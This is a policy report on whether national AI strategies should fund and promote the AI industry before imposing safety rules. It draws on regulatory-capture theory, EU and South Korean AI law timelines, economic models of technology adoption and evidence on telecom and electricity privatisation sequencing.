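# Promotion before safety rules: does the order matter in national AI strategies?

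## What it means to put promotion before safety rules

Governments that want an artificial intelligence (AI) industry usually support it with money, computing power and other help, and write rules to keep its products from doing harm. The support and the rules seldom take effect at the same time. Suppose a government pays this year for data centres where companies train and run AI systems, and plans to impose safety duties on those companies in three years. By then the country has an AI industry, with employees, investors, suppliers and towns that partly depend on it. Will the government still be able to impose the duties?

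Some people worry that early government support helps AI companies resist safety rules later. Others reply that governments overrule industries quite often, that some companies want rules, and that nobody can write good rules for a technology before seeing it in use. Similar disputes have arisen over telephone companies, clean energy and banks.

### The terms

*Promotion* is public support that helps an industry grow, as when a town encourages street food by giving food trucks free spots on its main square. *Safety rules* are binding duties meant to prevent harm, with a penalty for breaking them. The town might, for example, require every truck to keep its meat cold and fine owners who don't. If it only asks owners to follow a hygiene code, that is a guideline, not a safety rule. *Sequence* is the order in which promotion and safety rules take effect. If the free spots open in May and the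 cold-storage rule starts in September, promotion came first, even if the council announced both in March.

The owners may then form an association that phones councillors and prints leaflets at election time. The association is then a *lobby*, an organised group that tries to influence policy through contacts with officials, campaign money, expertise or public messages. *Policy feedback* occurs when a policy changes who has an interest and who has power, and so changes later policy. Here, the free pitches have given twenty owners a reason to attend council meetings about meat temperatures, which nobody in town had before. If the inspector overlooks warm meat year after year because the association wants it, and customers fall ill, the town has a case of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator or legislature serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense.

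Scholars argue about capture more than about any of the other terms. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory in 1971, held that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes Stigler, adds that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Stigler's theory was about regulation that an industry wants, such as licences that keep competitors out, whereas the usual fear with AI is too little regulation. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a book on capture, call that "corrosive capture". Wallach, reviewing the book in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, says the older theorists would not have recognised it as capture.

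Under Carpenter and Moss's strict test, regulation is captured only if it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry intended and caused the move. They concede, according to Wallach, that probably no case on record passes this test without controversy. It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether a government weakened a rule, which anyone can check by comparing the rule and its enforcement before and after. Calling the change capture also takes a defensible view of what the public interest required.

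### Kinds of support and kinds of duty

AI promotion comes in several forms, and each gives companies something different to defend. A grant pays part of the cost of a project and then ends. A tax break usually lasts until legislators repeal it, so the companies that benefit have a reason to watch every budget. Public computing power is a newer form. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, the European Commission has been converting its scientific supercomputers to train large AI models, and in 2025 it announced InvestAI, a €20 billion programme for "gigafactories" of a hundred thousand AI chips. Land and power permits cost the treasury little, but they can matter more than cash to a builder who cannot start without a grid connection. When the state buys AI systems, it may not want to switch them off. When it owns shares in an AI company, it loses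 money if a safety rule cuts the company's profits.

Safety duties differ mainly in how early they apply. Testing duties require developers to look for dangers in their own systems. In South Korea, developers of very large systems, defined partly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may have to identify, assess and reduce risks, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. Reporting duties require companies to give information to users or authorities. The same Korean law requires providers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, to notify users in advance that they are dealing with AI. Audits let an outsider check the company's own account. Bans prohibit a use altogether. The European Union (EU) has nine, including bans on social scoring and on apps that make sexual images of people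 without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

Liability acts last, by letting people who have been harmed sue for compensation. Most countries have some liability under ordinary law before they pass any AI statute, so it is rarely accurate to say that a country has no safety rules yet. Voluntary schemes, however, are easy to mistake for safety rules. The European Commission's AI Pact invites companies to meet the main obligations of the EU's AI Act ahead of time, but a company that signs up and then fails to meet them early breaks no law.

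### Why the dates mislead

A law can have four different dates: when legislators adopt it, when it enters into force and becomes part of the legal order, when companies must start complying with its duties, and when authorities can start fining companies that don't. The gaps between these dates can last years, as with the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act.

| Duty | Adopted | Entered into force | Began or begins to apply | Fines possible |
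| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: first eight bans | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| EU: duties on general-purpose AI models | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year |

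The EU dates come from *Article 113* of the AI Act as it now stands and from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which companies can use for many tasks and build into many products such as chatbots, had duties for a full year before the Commission could fine them. The date of the vote on the Korean law comes from Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026). The International Trade Administration describes the law's grace period, during which the ministry generally holds off on investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life.

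So the adoption of Europe's AI law in 2024 does not by itself show that Europe put rules first. That description is fair for the bans but doubtful for recruitment software, because the high-risk duties still apply to no one in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed these duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). The adoption of the Omnibus is also easy to misdate. The Parliament's research service puts it on 29 May 2026, but the regulation itself records the Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July.

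To determine sequence, this report dates each duty from the day it becomes binding and also notes when fines first become possible. A duty can matter even without fines, and the International Trade Administration tells American companies to check their compliance before they launch in Korea, regardless of the grace period. But a company weighing the consequences of a breach will probably care whether it can be fined.

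Support likewise counts from when it is paid out, rather than when it is pledged. For example, the AI Now Institute reports that President Emmanuel Macron announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for French AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Those pledges count as support only once the money is paid out.

Dating measures this way has a drawback, because companies react to announcements. A firm that expects a subsidy may hire lobbyists before the first payment arrives. A firm that expects a legal duty has every reason to lobby hardest between the rule's adoption and its application, when it can object to specific provisions and nobody yet has protections to lose. A case history therefore also has to record announcements, even though they do not determine which measure came first.

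### Four questions for every case

The same questions can be put to a telephone monopoly, an ethanol mandate or an AI law:

1. Did the support take effect before the safety rule?
2. Did the support create an organised industry, or strengthen one that already existed?
3. Did that industry work against the rule, or for it?
4. Did the government weaken the rule, and would it have weakened it without the support?

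The order of events can mostly be established from dated records. It is harder to establish whether support built the lobby, because an industry that was already well organised may have won the subsidy for that reason. Useful evidence would be new associations, new lobbying staff or higher political spending that appear after the subsidy, and more among recipients than among similar firms that received nothing.

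An industry's position on regulation can also be hard to predict. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied hard for the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, and Wallach suggests it wanted rules that would keep out new competitors. Companies in the same industry can disagree. The AI Now Institute treats limits on chip exports as part of America's support for its AI firms, yet Nvidia, which designs the chips, and the cloud company Oracle objected because the limits closed off foreign customers.

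Opposition can also be hard to see. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, and 13 named open advocacy. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news coverage of major AI events. They identified 27 patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Expert opinion and press reports are good evidence of how companies try to exert influence, but much weaker evidence of how far policy moved as a result.

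The Digital Omnibus weakened the AI Act in more than one way. It delayed the high-risk duties and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether some AI systems count as high-risk. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Raposo (2026), who argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU only gained time. The delay still removes protection until the new date, and whether it does lasting damage depends on what happens then.

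The hardest thing to know is whether a government would have weakened the rule anyway, since that depends on a counterfactual. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) makes the same point about capture in general, because every claim of capture assumes something about what public-spirited regulation would have looked like. The Omnibus illustrates this difficulty. Its official justification is that the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first of the high-risk standards came out only in October 2026. That alone might have forced a delay. But the same recital also cites consultations with stakeholders, so the text is consistent with lobbying too.

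Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, faults generations of research for stopping at a correlation between what an industry wanted and what it got. That correlation may reflect ordinary representation, a reasonable weighing of the industry's importance, or a real overlap between its interests and the public's, rather than capture. Wallach's review describes cases in which closer study overturned a familiar account. Writers on capture had long held that American broadcasters got the Federal Radio Commission to refuse more spectrum in 1927 to shut out rivals. Moss and Jonathan Decker found in the record that engineers, radio manufacturers and amateurs had opposed the expansion, while the broadcasters were divided. Some officials at the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill took bribes, but Christopher Carrigan concluded that the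 agency's priority on energy production followed a broad public consensus.

The drilling case suggests the most awkward rival explanation for AI. A government that believes its country must win a technological race will tend to both subsidize the industry and regulate it lightly. Subsidies would then come before weak rules in many countries, even if the subsidies never led to any lobbying.

One feasible benchmark, from an article in ProMarket, is whether officials' decisions follow the legislature's intent. This helps when an agency stops enforcing a law, but not when the legislature itself amends the law, as in the EU. In that case, it is more useful to compare the industry with a similar one that received no support, or to compare the government with one that supported the same industry and kept its rules.

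### A narrow claim and a wide one

The argument about order contains two claims that people often confuse. The narrow claim is that subsidies create the lobby, because public money creates firms or makes them dependent on public favour, and they organise to protect it. The wide claim is that growth creates the lobby, whoever pays for it.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, makes the broad claim that regulators can learn which rules they need only by watching a technology in use, but that the growth that makes this possible also gives the industry more political power to oppose them. Growth adds to that power to the extent that it brings votes among workers and suppliers, a message the public likes, money, and votes in the places where the electoral system makes them count. Earlier economic models asked when to let a risky industry grow so that its harms come to light. Callander adds the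 point about political power, but without a formal model. The paper's example is the cryptocurrency industry, whose largest firms used their huge market valuations to make it the biggest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. The example shows market success turning into campaign money, but not what effect the money had.

The two claims lead to different remedies. If the narrow claim is right, a government can protect its freedom to regulate by withholding support, delaying it or attaching conditions to it. If only the wide claim is right, withholding support achieves little wherever private capital funds the industry, and the government has to write its rules early or find a way to keep the industry's economic weight from giving it political influence.

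American experience so far seems to fit the wide claim better. According to the AI Now Institute, industry-aligned groups were already citing a race with China to argue against regulation in the mid-2010s, years before the government turned to direct investment and subsidies.

Public money may still matter more than its size suggests. Callander stresses that political power does not grow in proportion to market power. By that reasoning, a grant programme that spreads data centres over forty constituencies gives the industry more political power than the same sum spent on a single campus, because forty legislators have something to lose instead of one.

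Both claims also assume that a lobby, once it exists, will succeed in weakening the rules, which it may not. Engstrom, reviewing the American research, reports that concentrated interests often lose, "sometimes spectacularly", and that the diffuse public has won repeatedly on the environment, consumer protection and tax. Engstrom worries more about individual decisions on whether to enforce, which get far less scrutiny than rulemaking.

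## The arguments for rules first, promotion first and both together

Organised industries often lose, as Engstrom found, so a government that has built up an AI industry may still manage to regulate it. Its chances depend partly on when it tries, because a government has more power over an industry early on but knows better how to use that power later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). For example, when the first food truck parks on a town square, the council could impose almost any rule, but it doesn't yet know whether the trouble will come from warm meat or exhaust fumes. Three summers later it knows, but rules are harder to impose because the square has twenty trucks whose owners have loans to repay.

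### Rules first

For a mature technology, Callander argues, policymakers can simply impose the best rule before the industry gets strong. They can't do that for AI because nobody knows the best rule yet, and the growth that would reveal it also gives the industry more votes, money and public sympathy. These give the industry influence because politicians can safely ignore people whose votes won't change over the issue, but not a group that can deliver votes. By the time regulators know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to stop it.

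Companies also know more about the harms than regulators do. Callander cites joint work with Li in which regulators struggle to get this information from companies that hope to profit, and struggle more as competition increases. The companies that arrived first can also use their influence against rivals by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own designs. Later entrants then have a reason to copy those designs, and the country may never try an alternative that would have been easier to make safe. Callander does not oppose growth, and the paper sketches ways to keep market power from turning into political power.

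The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the public usually doesn't outvote an industry, though in principle it could. Suppose a subsidy costs 50 million taxpayers €2 each and gives ten companies €10 million each. Each company will readily pay for a lobbyist, while hardly any taxpayer will spend an evening opposing a €2 cost. A safety rule can create the same imbalance when a few developers pay for it and each member of the public gains only a little protection.

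Olson's logic explains why small groups organise, but not why an earlier subsidy should matter. Coate and Morris (1995) pointed out this gap in *Policy Persistence*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1999. If farmers are organised well enough to keep a subsidy, they were presumably organised well enough to win it in the first place, so the earlier subsidy explains nothing unless it changed something. Coate and Morris argue that firms invest to benefit from a policy, and that this investment makes the policy worth more to them.

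Invented numbers can illustrate how this works in their model. A firm earns 10 a year in its usual business. In a second business it would earn 14 with a subsidy and 6 without one, and moving in either direction costs 2. If the firm has never moved, next year's subsidy is worth 2 to it, the extra 4 in profit minus the cost of moving. If an earlier subsidy has already led it to move, next year's is worth 6, because without it the firm would lose the extra 4 and also pay 2 to move back. If persuading the politicians costs 4, only the firm that has already moved will lobby, and it will win. The gap between the two values is always twice the cost of moving, so it disappears when moving is free.

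By this logic, support is most likely to produce a stubborn lobby when it gets companies to build things they can't easily use for anything else. Subsidising a data centre fits that description better than subsidising a start-up that rents computing power by the hour. Coate and Morris explain why firms fight to keep a subsidy, but their argument needs a further step to cover safety rules. A company with a half-subsidised data centre loses more from a rule that cuts its revenue than a company that never built one. This is also true if private investors paid for the data centre, so the mechanism supports the broad claim that growth creates the lobby about as well as the narrow claim that subsidies do.

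The result also depends on who can lobby. In the model only the firm can, because each citizen's share of the cost is too small to organise over. If citizens did organise, they could defeat a subsidy that wastes money. A group of firms may also fail to lobby together, because each would rather let the others pay. Coate and Morris also conclude that a government may refuse a temporary subsidy that would leave everybody better off if it expects the subsidy to become permanent. This should worry supporters of rules first as much as anyone.

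Olson later took the argument much further in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He argued that stable societies accumulate organised groups until reform stalls. If so, old, rich countries should have the most trouble changing their rules. In *How Reform Happens*, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026) tested this on 3,590 attempts to reform business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. Richer countries tried more often and succeeded more often, although each reform changed less. The economists suggest that rich countries may be better at compensating those who lose from reform.

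This is good evidence against general paralysis, but it is only loosely relevant to AI. Djankov and colleagues mostly measured whether rules became friendlier to business, and industry lobbies would often have supported such reforms, although many countries, particularly rich ones, made their labour rules stricter over the period, and many gave small shareholders more protection against company insiders. Most AI safety duties need a new law, and reforms that needed one failed more often than reforms that only put an existing law online. Even in rich countries, 80% of the first kind passed, against 95% of the second.

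### Promotion first

The case for promoting first begins with the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that an early rule may be wrong, and a government needs to see the technology in use to find the right one. Economists disagree about how much a government could learn just by waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best policy is to let sectors adopt gradually, with the least dangerous first. In one calculation, they assumed that the chance of a disaster was 20%, that it would take 20 years on average to arrive if it was coming, and that half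 of the adopting sectors could not switch back. Full adoption took about 40 years when the new technology improved by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improved by 3.8%.

In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because a short delay sacrifices little when the future gains are very large. This holds only where the possible damage exceeds what a sector would gain from the technology. Where the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Companies left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and a subsidy for adoption would lead them to adopt even earlier.

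Much of this rests on Acemoglu and Lensman's explicit assumption that bad news arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only if people use the technology, and sooner if more people use it.

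Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 3 in each period if it is harmful, and the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it is. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2 (40% of 3, minus the benefit of 1), so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would ban it. But if everyone uses AI in the first period, the regulator finds out for certain whether it is harmful. In the 40% case it stops, and in the 60% case it carries on and gains 1. Counting the second period at nine-tenths of the first, that adds 0.54, for a total expected gain of 0.34. Full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 49%, compared with 33% without learning.

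The calculation depends on the regulator being able to reverse adoption. If adoption can't be reversed, Gans finds that an optimistic regulator should slow down, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, while one who is only slightly pessimistic may still want to allow limited use to learn from it.

The kind of learning that applies probably varies by harm. A laboratory can test a drug before anyone sells it, and Gans accepts that similar tests suit AI in areas that already work this way, such as medicine and product safety. Testing is harder when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI might make students lazy in its first year and later give them a patient private tutor, and no test before release would show whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may produce knowledge, but leave the question to later work.

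Early rules also have drawbacks. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law, so even the prospect of a rule may discourage inventors. Others fear that rules will become outdated. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* describes the EU's AI Act as comprehensive but expresses doubt that it will stay relevant as the technology changes. A more practical problem is that a legislature can adopt a duty before engineers have agreed on how to meet it, as in Europe, where late standards led to the postponement of high-risk duties.

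These are reasons to let people use AI before regulating it heavily, but only partly reasons to subsidise it. Public money for training ever larger models does little to show how chatbots affect schoolchildren. Funding supervised trials in fifty schools would show more and create a much smaller lobby. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, makes a similar recommendation, to run small experiments while the damage can still be limited instead of pausing. Gans's economic paper also favours public funding for AI designs that the market neglects, so that regulators can steer companies towards an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful. Such promotion would make later rules easier to impose.

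Neither model includes industry lobbying. Gans's regulator discovers the harm and stops the technology without opposition. In Callander's account, regulators still learn by doing, but their power to reverse course shrinks as the industry grows. A government then has to compare how fast it learns with how fast the industry gains political power.

### An illustration: the race in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, the industry's political strength starts at 1, and the industry can block any safety rule once its strength reaches 8. Without a subsidy, its strength grows by 50% a year, and regulators need four years to learn which rule they want and get it into force. With a subsidy, its strength doubles every year. Regulators also learn faster because there is more to observe, but it isn't obvious how much faster.

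| Case | Growth a year | Industry can block rules after | Rule is ready after | Industry's strength by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No subsidy | 50% | 5.1 years | 4 years | 5.1 |
| Subsidy, learning slightly faster | 100% | 3 years | 3.5 years | 11.3 |
| Subsidy, learning much faster | 100% | 3 years | 2.5 years | 5.7 |

In the second case, regulators learn faster with the subsidy than without it, but the subsidy still makes the rule half a year too late. In the third case, regulators have half a year to spare. A government can promote first without losing the rule as long as it can produce the rule in less time than the industry needs to become able to block it. The time the industry needs is log 8 divided by log (1 + growth rate), which gives the 5.1 and the 3.

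The condition is easier to meet if regulators need only a large enough industry to learn from. Without the subsidy, they were ready when the industry reached a strength of 5.1. If that strength is always what they need, they would be ready after about 2.3 years with the subsidy. The industry must pass 5.1 before it reaches 8, so no growth rate could make the rule late.

A subsidy therefore does harm because it makes the industry grow faster, while some of the work of regulating it takes the same time however big the industry is. Officials have to investigate accidents, legislators have to draft and vote, and engineers have to write standards. The EU adopted its duties on general-purpose models more than two years before it could fine anyone for breaching them. An industry that doubles every year more than quadruples in that time. Governments that want to promote first could gain a good deal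 by doing the slow legal work in advance and leaving the details until they know more.

Nobody has measured the real threshold that the 8 stands for, and there may not be a sharp one. An industry can usually delay or soften a rule some time before it can block it. Many people also dispute that the whole industry would oppose the rule, as it does in the illustration.

### Who gains from the rule

The main objection to the race is that a stronger industry does not always want weaker rules. Its position depends on who gains from a rule and who pays for it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two kinds of company that build AI together. A creator makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can spend money to make the product safer, which increases the revenue they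 share. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the specialist, the creator or both.

The table applies their formulas to the simplest version of the model, in which both companies have equal costs and split the revenue evenly.

| Minimum safety level | Safety the creator builds in | Safety of the final product | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
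| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the creator, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows a safety rule that makes the product less safe. Without a rule, the creator spends something on safety because the specialist won't make up the whole difference. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, the creator can spend nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. Product safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero, even though both companies comply with the law. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both companies share in the revenue and their costs rise as the model assumes.

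In the last row, where the rule binds both companies, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third. A voluntary agreement to do the same would not have held, because the creator spends first and the specialist then does better by cutting its own share of the work. A legal minimum prevents that cut, so each company can spend more without that risk. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies publicly call for regulation.

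If a rule is like the one in the last row, a bigger industry would help to pass it, and the race in the illustration wouldn't take place. But in the third row, a strict rule on the specialist alone produces the same safety as the rule on both, and the creator keeps all the profit. In the paper, the two sides bargain over the revenue after the regulator announces the rule, so a real specialist might win back some of that profit. Still, if a government subsidises the makers of large models, they may accept safety rules but lobby to have their customers bear them.

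The optimistic result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. That is plausible for a hospital buying a screening tool, but less so when the harm falls on outsiders, such as the victims of a fraud committed with a chatbot's help, and companies then have much less reason to want the rule. The model also has a single creator with no rivals. Real developers can favour a rule because it hurts competitors, as Philip Morris apparently did with tobacco regulation, and the first movers in Callander's account would have the same motive. A lobby's support for a rule is therefore a sign that a government can probably pass it, but weak evidence that the rule protects anyone.

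### Support and rules together

If what a lobby pushes for depends on who gains, a government can try to choose early measures that build support for later ones. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) developed this idea for Eastern Europe after communism, where governments had to decide how fast and in what order to introduce markets. Nobody knew how the reforms would turn out for the country or for themselves. In the model, gradual programmes were easier to start, and the best order was one in which each reform created a constituency for the next. Gradual reform could also attract more investment, because investors had less to gain by waiting to see the results.

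In the food truck example, the council would first pay for a shared cold store beside the square and then require cold meat. Owners who already rent space in the store could meet the rule at almost no cost, and they would want their competitors to meet it too. For AI, a government might fund independent testing laboratories and then pass a law that requires tests. The laboratories would lobby for the law because it brings them customers. Dewatripont and Roland also found that gradual reform may be harder to undo because people invest in response to it. Coate and Morris's mechanism would then protect the rule, as companies that have paid to comply with it have less to gain from its repeal.

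This argument depends on the kind of support a government gives. Cold storage creates allies for the hygiene rule, while free pitches on their own create stall owners who would rather not have one. A government that gives AI companies cheap electricity and hopes gratitude will make them accept a later safety law is not following Dewatripont and Roland's advice.

Buying the industry's consent is also risky. *Reform Implementation Under Sequential Bargaining*, by Castro and Coen-Pirani, studies governments that compensate the losers from a series of reforms. Generous payments encourage other groups to organise against the next reform just to get paid. Smaller payments discourage this, but the groups with the most to lose may then block the reform.

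The gradual approach also depends on the second step being taken. Martinelli and Tommasi (1995), in *Economic reforms and political constraints*, modelled a country in which strongly organised groups can veto reforms that hurt them and the government can't commit itself to future policy. In some such cases only a far-reaching reform can succeed, even if it is quite costly, and they offer this as one reason why several Latin American countries chose radical programmes. The parallel for AI is a company that accepts the subsidies in the first law and uses what it has gained to stop the second. Roland, in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, describes gradualism and the "big bang" as two ways to achieve a reform that a later government can't easily undo. Gradualists build support step by step, while advocates of a big bang do as much as possible at once when opposition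 is weak.

Which approach suits AI depends largely on whether the industry can already block a law. If it can't, a government has time to build political support for rules in stages. If it nearly can, a single law that gives companies grants and imposes safety duties on them may be the better choice. That works only if both parts take effect at the same time. If the grants begin at once and the duties three years later, the companies have three years to get the duties changed.

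## Telecommunications: setting up the regulator before or after the sale

Telephone reform shows what can happen when an industry gets its advantages years before its rules. Most countries once had a single state-owned telephone company, and in poor countries it served few people. In 1981 Africa had 0.8 telephones per hundred people and Latin America had 5.5, compared with 83.7 in the United States (figures cited in Wallsten 1999, *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation*). In the 1980s governments began to sell these companies, partly under pressure from the World Bank. Many also let in competitors and set up a regulator outside the ministry that had run the telephones.

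Countries opened their telephone companies to private capital and set up regulators in different orders. In *Telecommunications Reform and Performance*, Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda count 80 countries that let private capital into their fixed-line telephone company between 1991 and 2003, and 116 that set up a separate regulator. On average, rich countries took both steps in 1997, while developing countries let in private capital in 1997 and set up the regulator in 1998. But some countries had a regulator years before the sale, and others years after it.

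Here, promotion means the *exclusivity period* that many governments attached to the sale, during which nobody else may compete with the company. The sale itself is not promotion, since the state receives money for it. The rules are the regulator's powers over prices and over *interconnection*, the link that lets one company's customers call another's. Without power over interconnection, the regulator cannot stop the old monopoly from shutting out a new rival by refusing to connect its calls. These rules protect people from high prices and bad service rather than from injury, so they are only a rough stand-in for safety rules.

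A hypothetical example shows why the order might matter. Suppose a telephone company is worth $10 billion as an unsupervised monopoly and $7 billion under a regulator. If the regulator comes first, buyers pay $7 billion and lose nothing when it does its job. If the sale comes first and they pay $10 billion, a regulator set up later would cost them $3 billion, so they have good reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to prevent it. But buyers who expect a later regulator with unknown powers may offer less than $10 billion, and possibly less than $7 billion.

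### Phone lines, investment and sale prices

Wallsten's 1999 study covers 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997. Its fixed-effects regression in effect compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries such as Chile and Malawi don't distort the result. The regression also controls for income, population and several other variables.

| Outcome | Sale without a separate regulator | Sale with a separate regulator |
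| --- | --- | --- |
| Main lines per 100 people | 1.5 fewer | 0.2 fewer |
| Line capacity per 100 people | 1.5 fewer | 0.1 more |
| Payphones per million people | 220 fewer | 650 more |

The first figure is large given that the countries averaged only about 4.5 lines per hundred people. Competition had better results than either kind of sale. Each mobile operator that the old monopoly didn't own was associated with about 0.2 more main lines per hundred people and a local call about one US cent cheaper.

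The 1999 study tests whether having a regulator mattered, not whether it mattered to set one up before the sale. Wallsten (2002), *Does sequencing matter?*, tests the order with data on about 200 countries from 1985 to 1999. Countries that set up a separate regulator before selling the telecom company had more telecom investment, fixed lines and mobile phones than countries that did not. Buyers also paid more for the company in those countries. The published version, Wallsten (2003), *Of Carts and Horses*, reports the same pattern.

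The price result matters most to anyone who fears that early rules scare off investors. Wallsten's explanation is that investors want compensation for risk when they don't know what the rules will be. In the invented example, buyers who know they will face a regulator would pay $7 billion, while buyers who don't know might pay $6 billion.

Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran (2002), in *An assessment of telecommunications reform in developing countries*, studied 86 countries from 1985 to 1999 and found fewer main lines where governments introduced competition after the sale instead of at the same time. Countries that sold the company, allowed competition and had an independent regulator did best, with 8% more main lines and 21% higher productivity than in years of partial or no reform. These gains were modest compared with growth of 5% a year in lines per person and 9% a year in productivity, which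 Fink and colleagues attribute to technical progress and other causes unrelated to policy. At those rates, the gains from full reform were equal to about a year and a half of ordinary growth in lines and a little over two years of growth in productivity.

The findings for electricity are similar. Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries*, studied 25 countries from 1985 to 2001. Privatisation, regulation and competition each made no statistically significant difference on their own. However, countries that set up the regulator before the sale generated more electricity per person and had more generating capacity. Those that introduced competition before the sale also used their capacity better, although the evidence for this order is statistically weaker. The effects of the two orders are hard to separate,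 because countries that had competition before the sale usually had a regulator by then. The results for labour productivity are inconclusive, largely because the employment data are poor.

The most mixed results come from the Middle East and North Africa. Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, studied 17 countries there from 1995 to 2010. In their simplest regression, a sale on its own roughly halves the number of fixed lines per person, and having a regulator beforehand almost exactly cancels the loss. In their main estimates, however, local calls cost more where the regulator came first. Cambini and colleagues suggest that the regulator may have been captured, or that high prices may have been a way to attract investors.

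Cambini and colleagues also tested whether a regulator should come before competition, and for fixed lines they found that it should not. Countries that set up the regulator first had fewer fixed lines, lower productivity and more expensive calls, while mobile phones were unaffected. They think only capture by the old monopoly can explain the lost productivity. This is a strong conclusion because they did not measure capture, but it is plausible. In seven of the 17 countries, the state still owned the fixed-line monopoly in 2010, so a nominally independent regulator was supervising its own government's company.

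The size of the estimates deserves little trust. Only four countries in the sample sold first and regulated later, and three of those (Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) are rich Gulf states. In the main regression, which tries to correct for the fact that countries chose their order, setting up the regulator before the sale multiplies fixed lines by about 200 compared with the reverse order. That effect is implausibly large, which suggests that 17 countries are too few for this method.

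### The price of a guaranteed monopoly

Governments sometimes promise a monopoly to a telecommunications company they are selling, mostly for the money, even though competition is the reform that seems to work best. Wallsten (2000), in *Telecommunications Privatization in Developing Countries*, describes these exclusivity periods as a way to raise the sale price and so the government's revenue, though they may delay better service.

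Later work supported both points. Wallsten (2004), in *Privatizing Monopolies in Developing Countries*, used data on 32 telephone companies from 28 countries. Companies with an exclusivity period sold for significantly more but then invested significantly less in their networks, and their countries had fewer payphones and mobile phones and less international calling. Estache and colleagues also cite Li and Xu, who studied a much larger set of countries and found that exclusivity reduces the gains from privatisation.

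A monopoly raises the sale price because buyers expect higher profits, and setting up a regulator before the sale raises it because buyers are surer of the profits they expect. A finance minister who wants a good price can therefore use either, but only the monopoly leaves an owner who has paid to have no competitors. It is hard to say which raises the price more, because the two results come from different samples.

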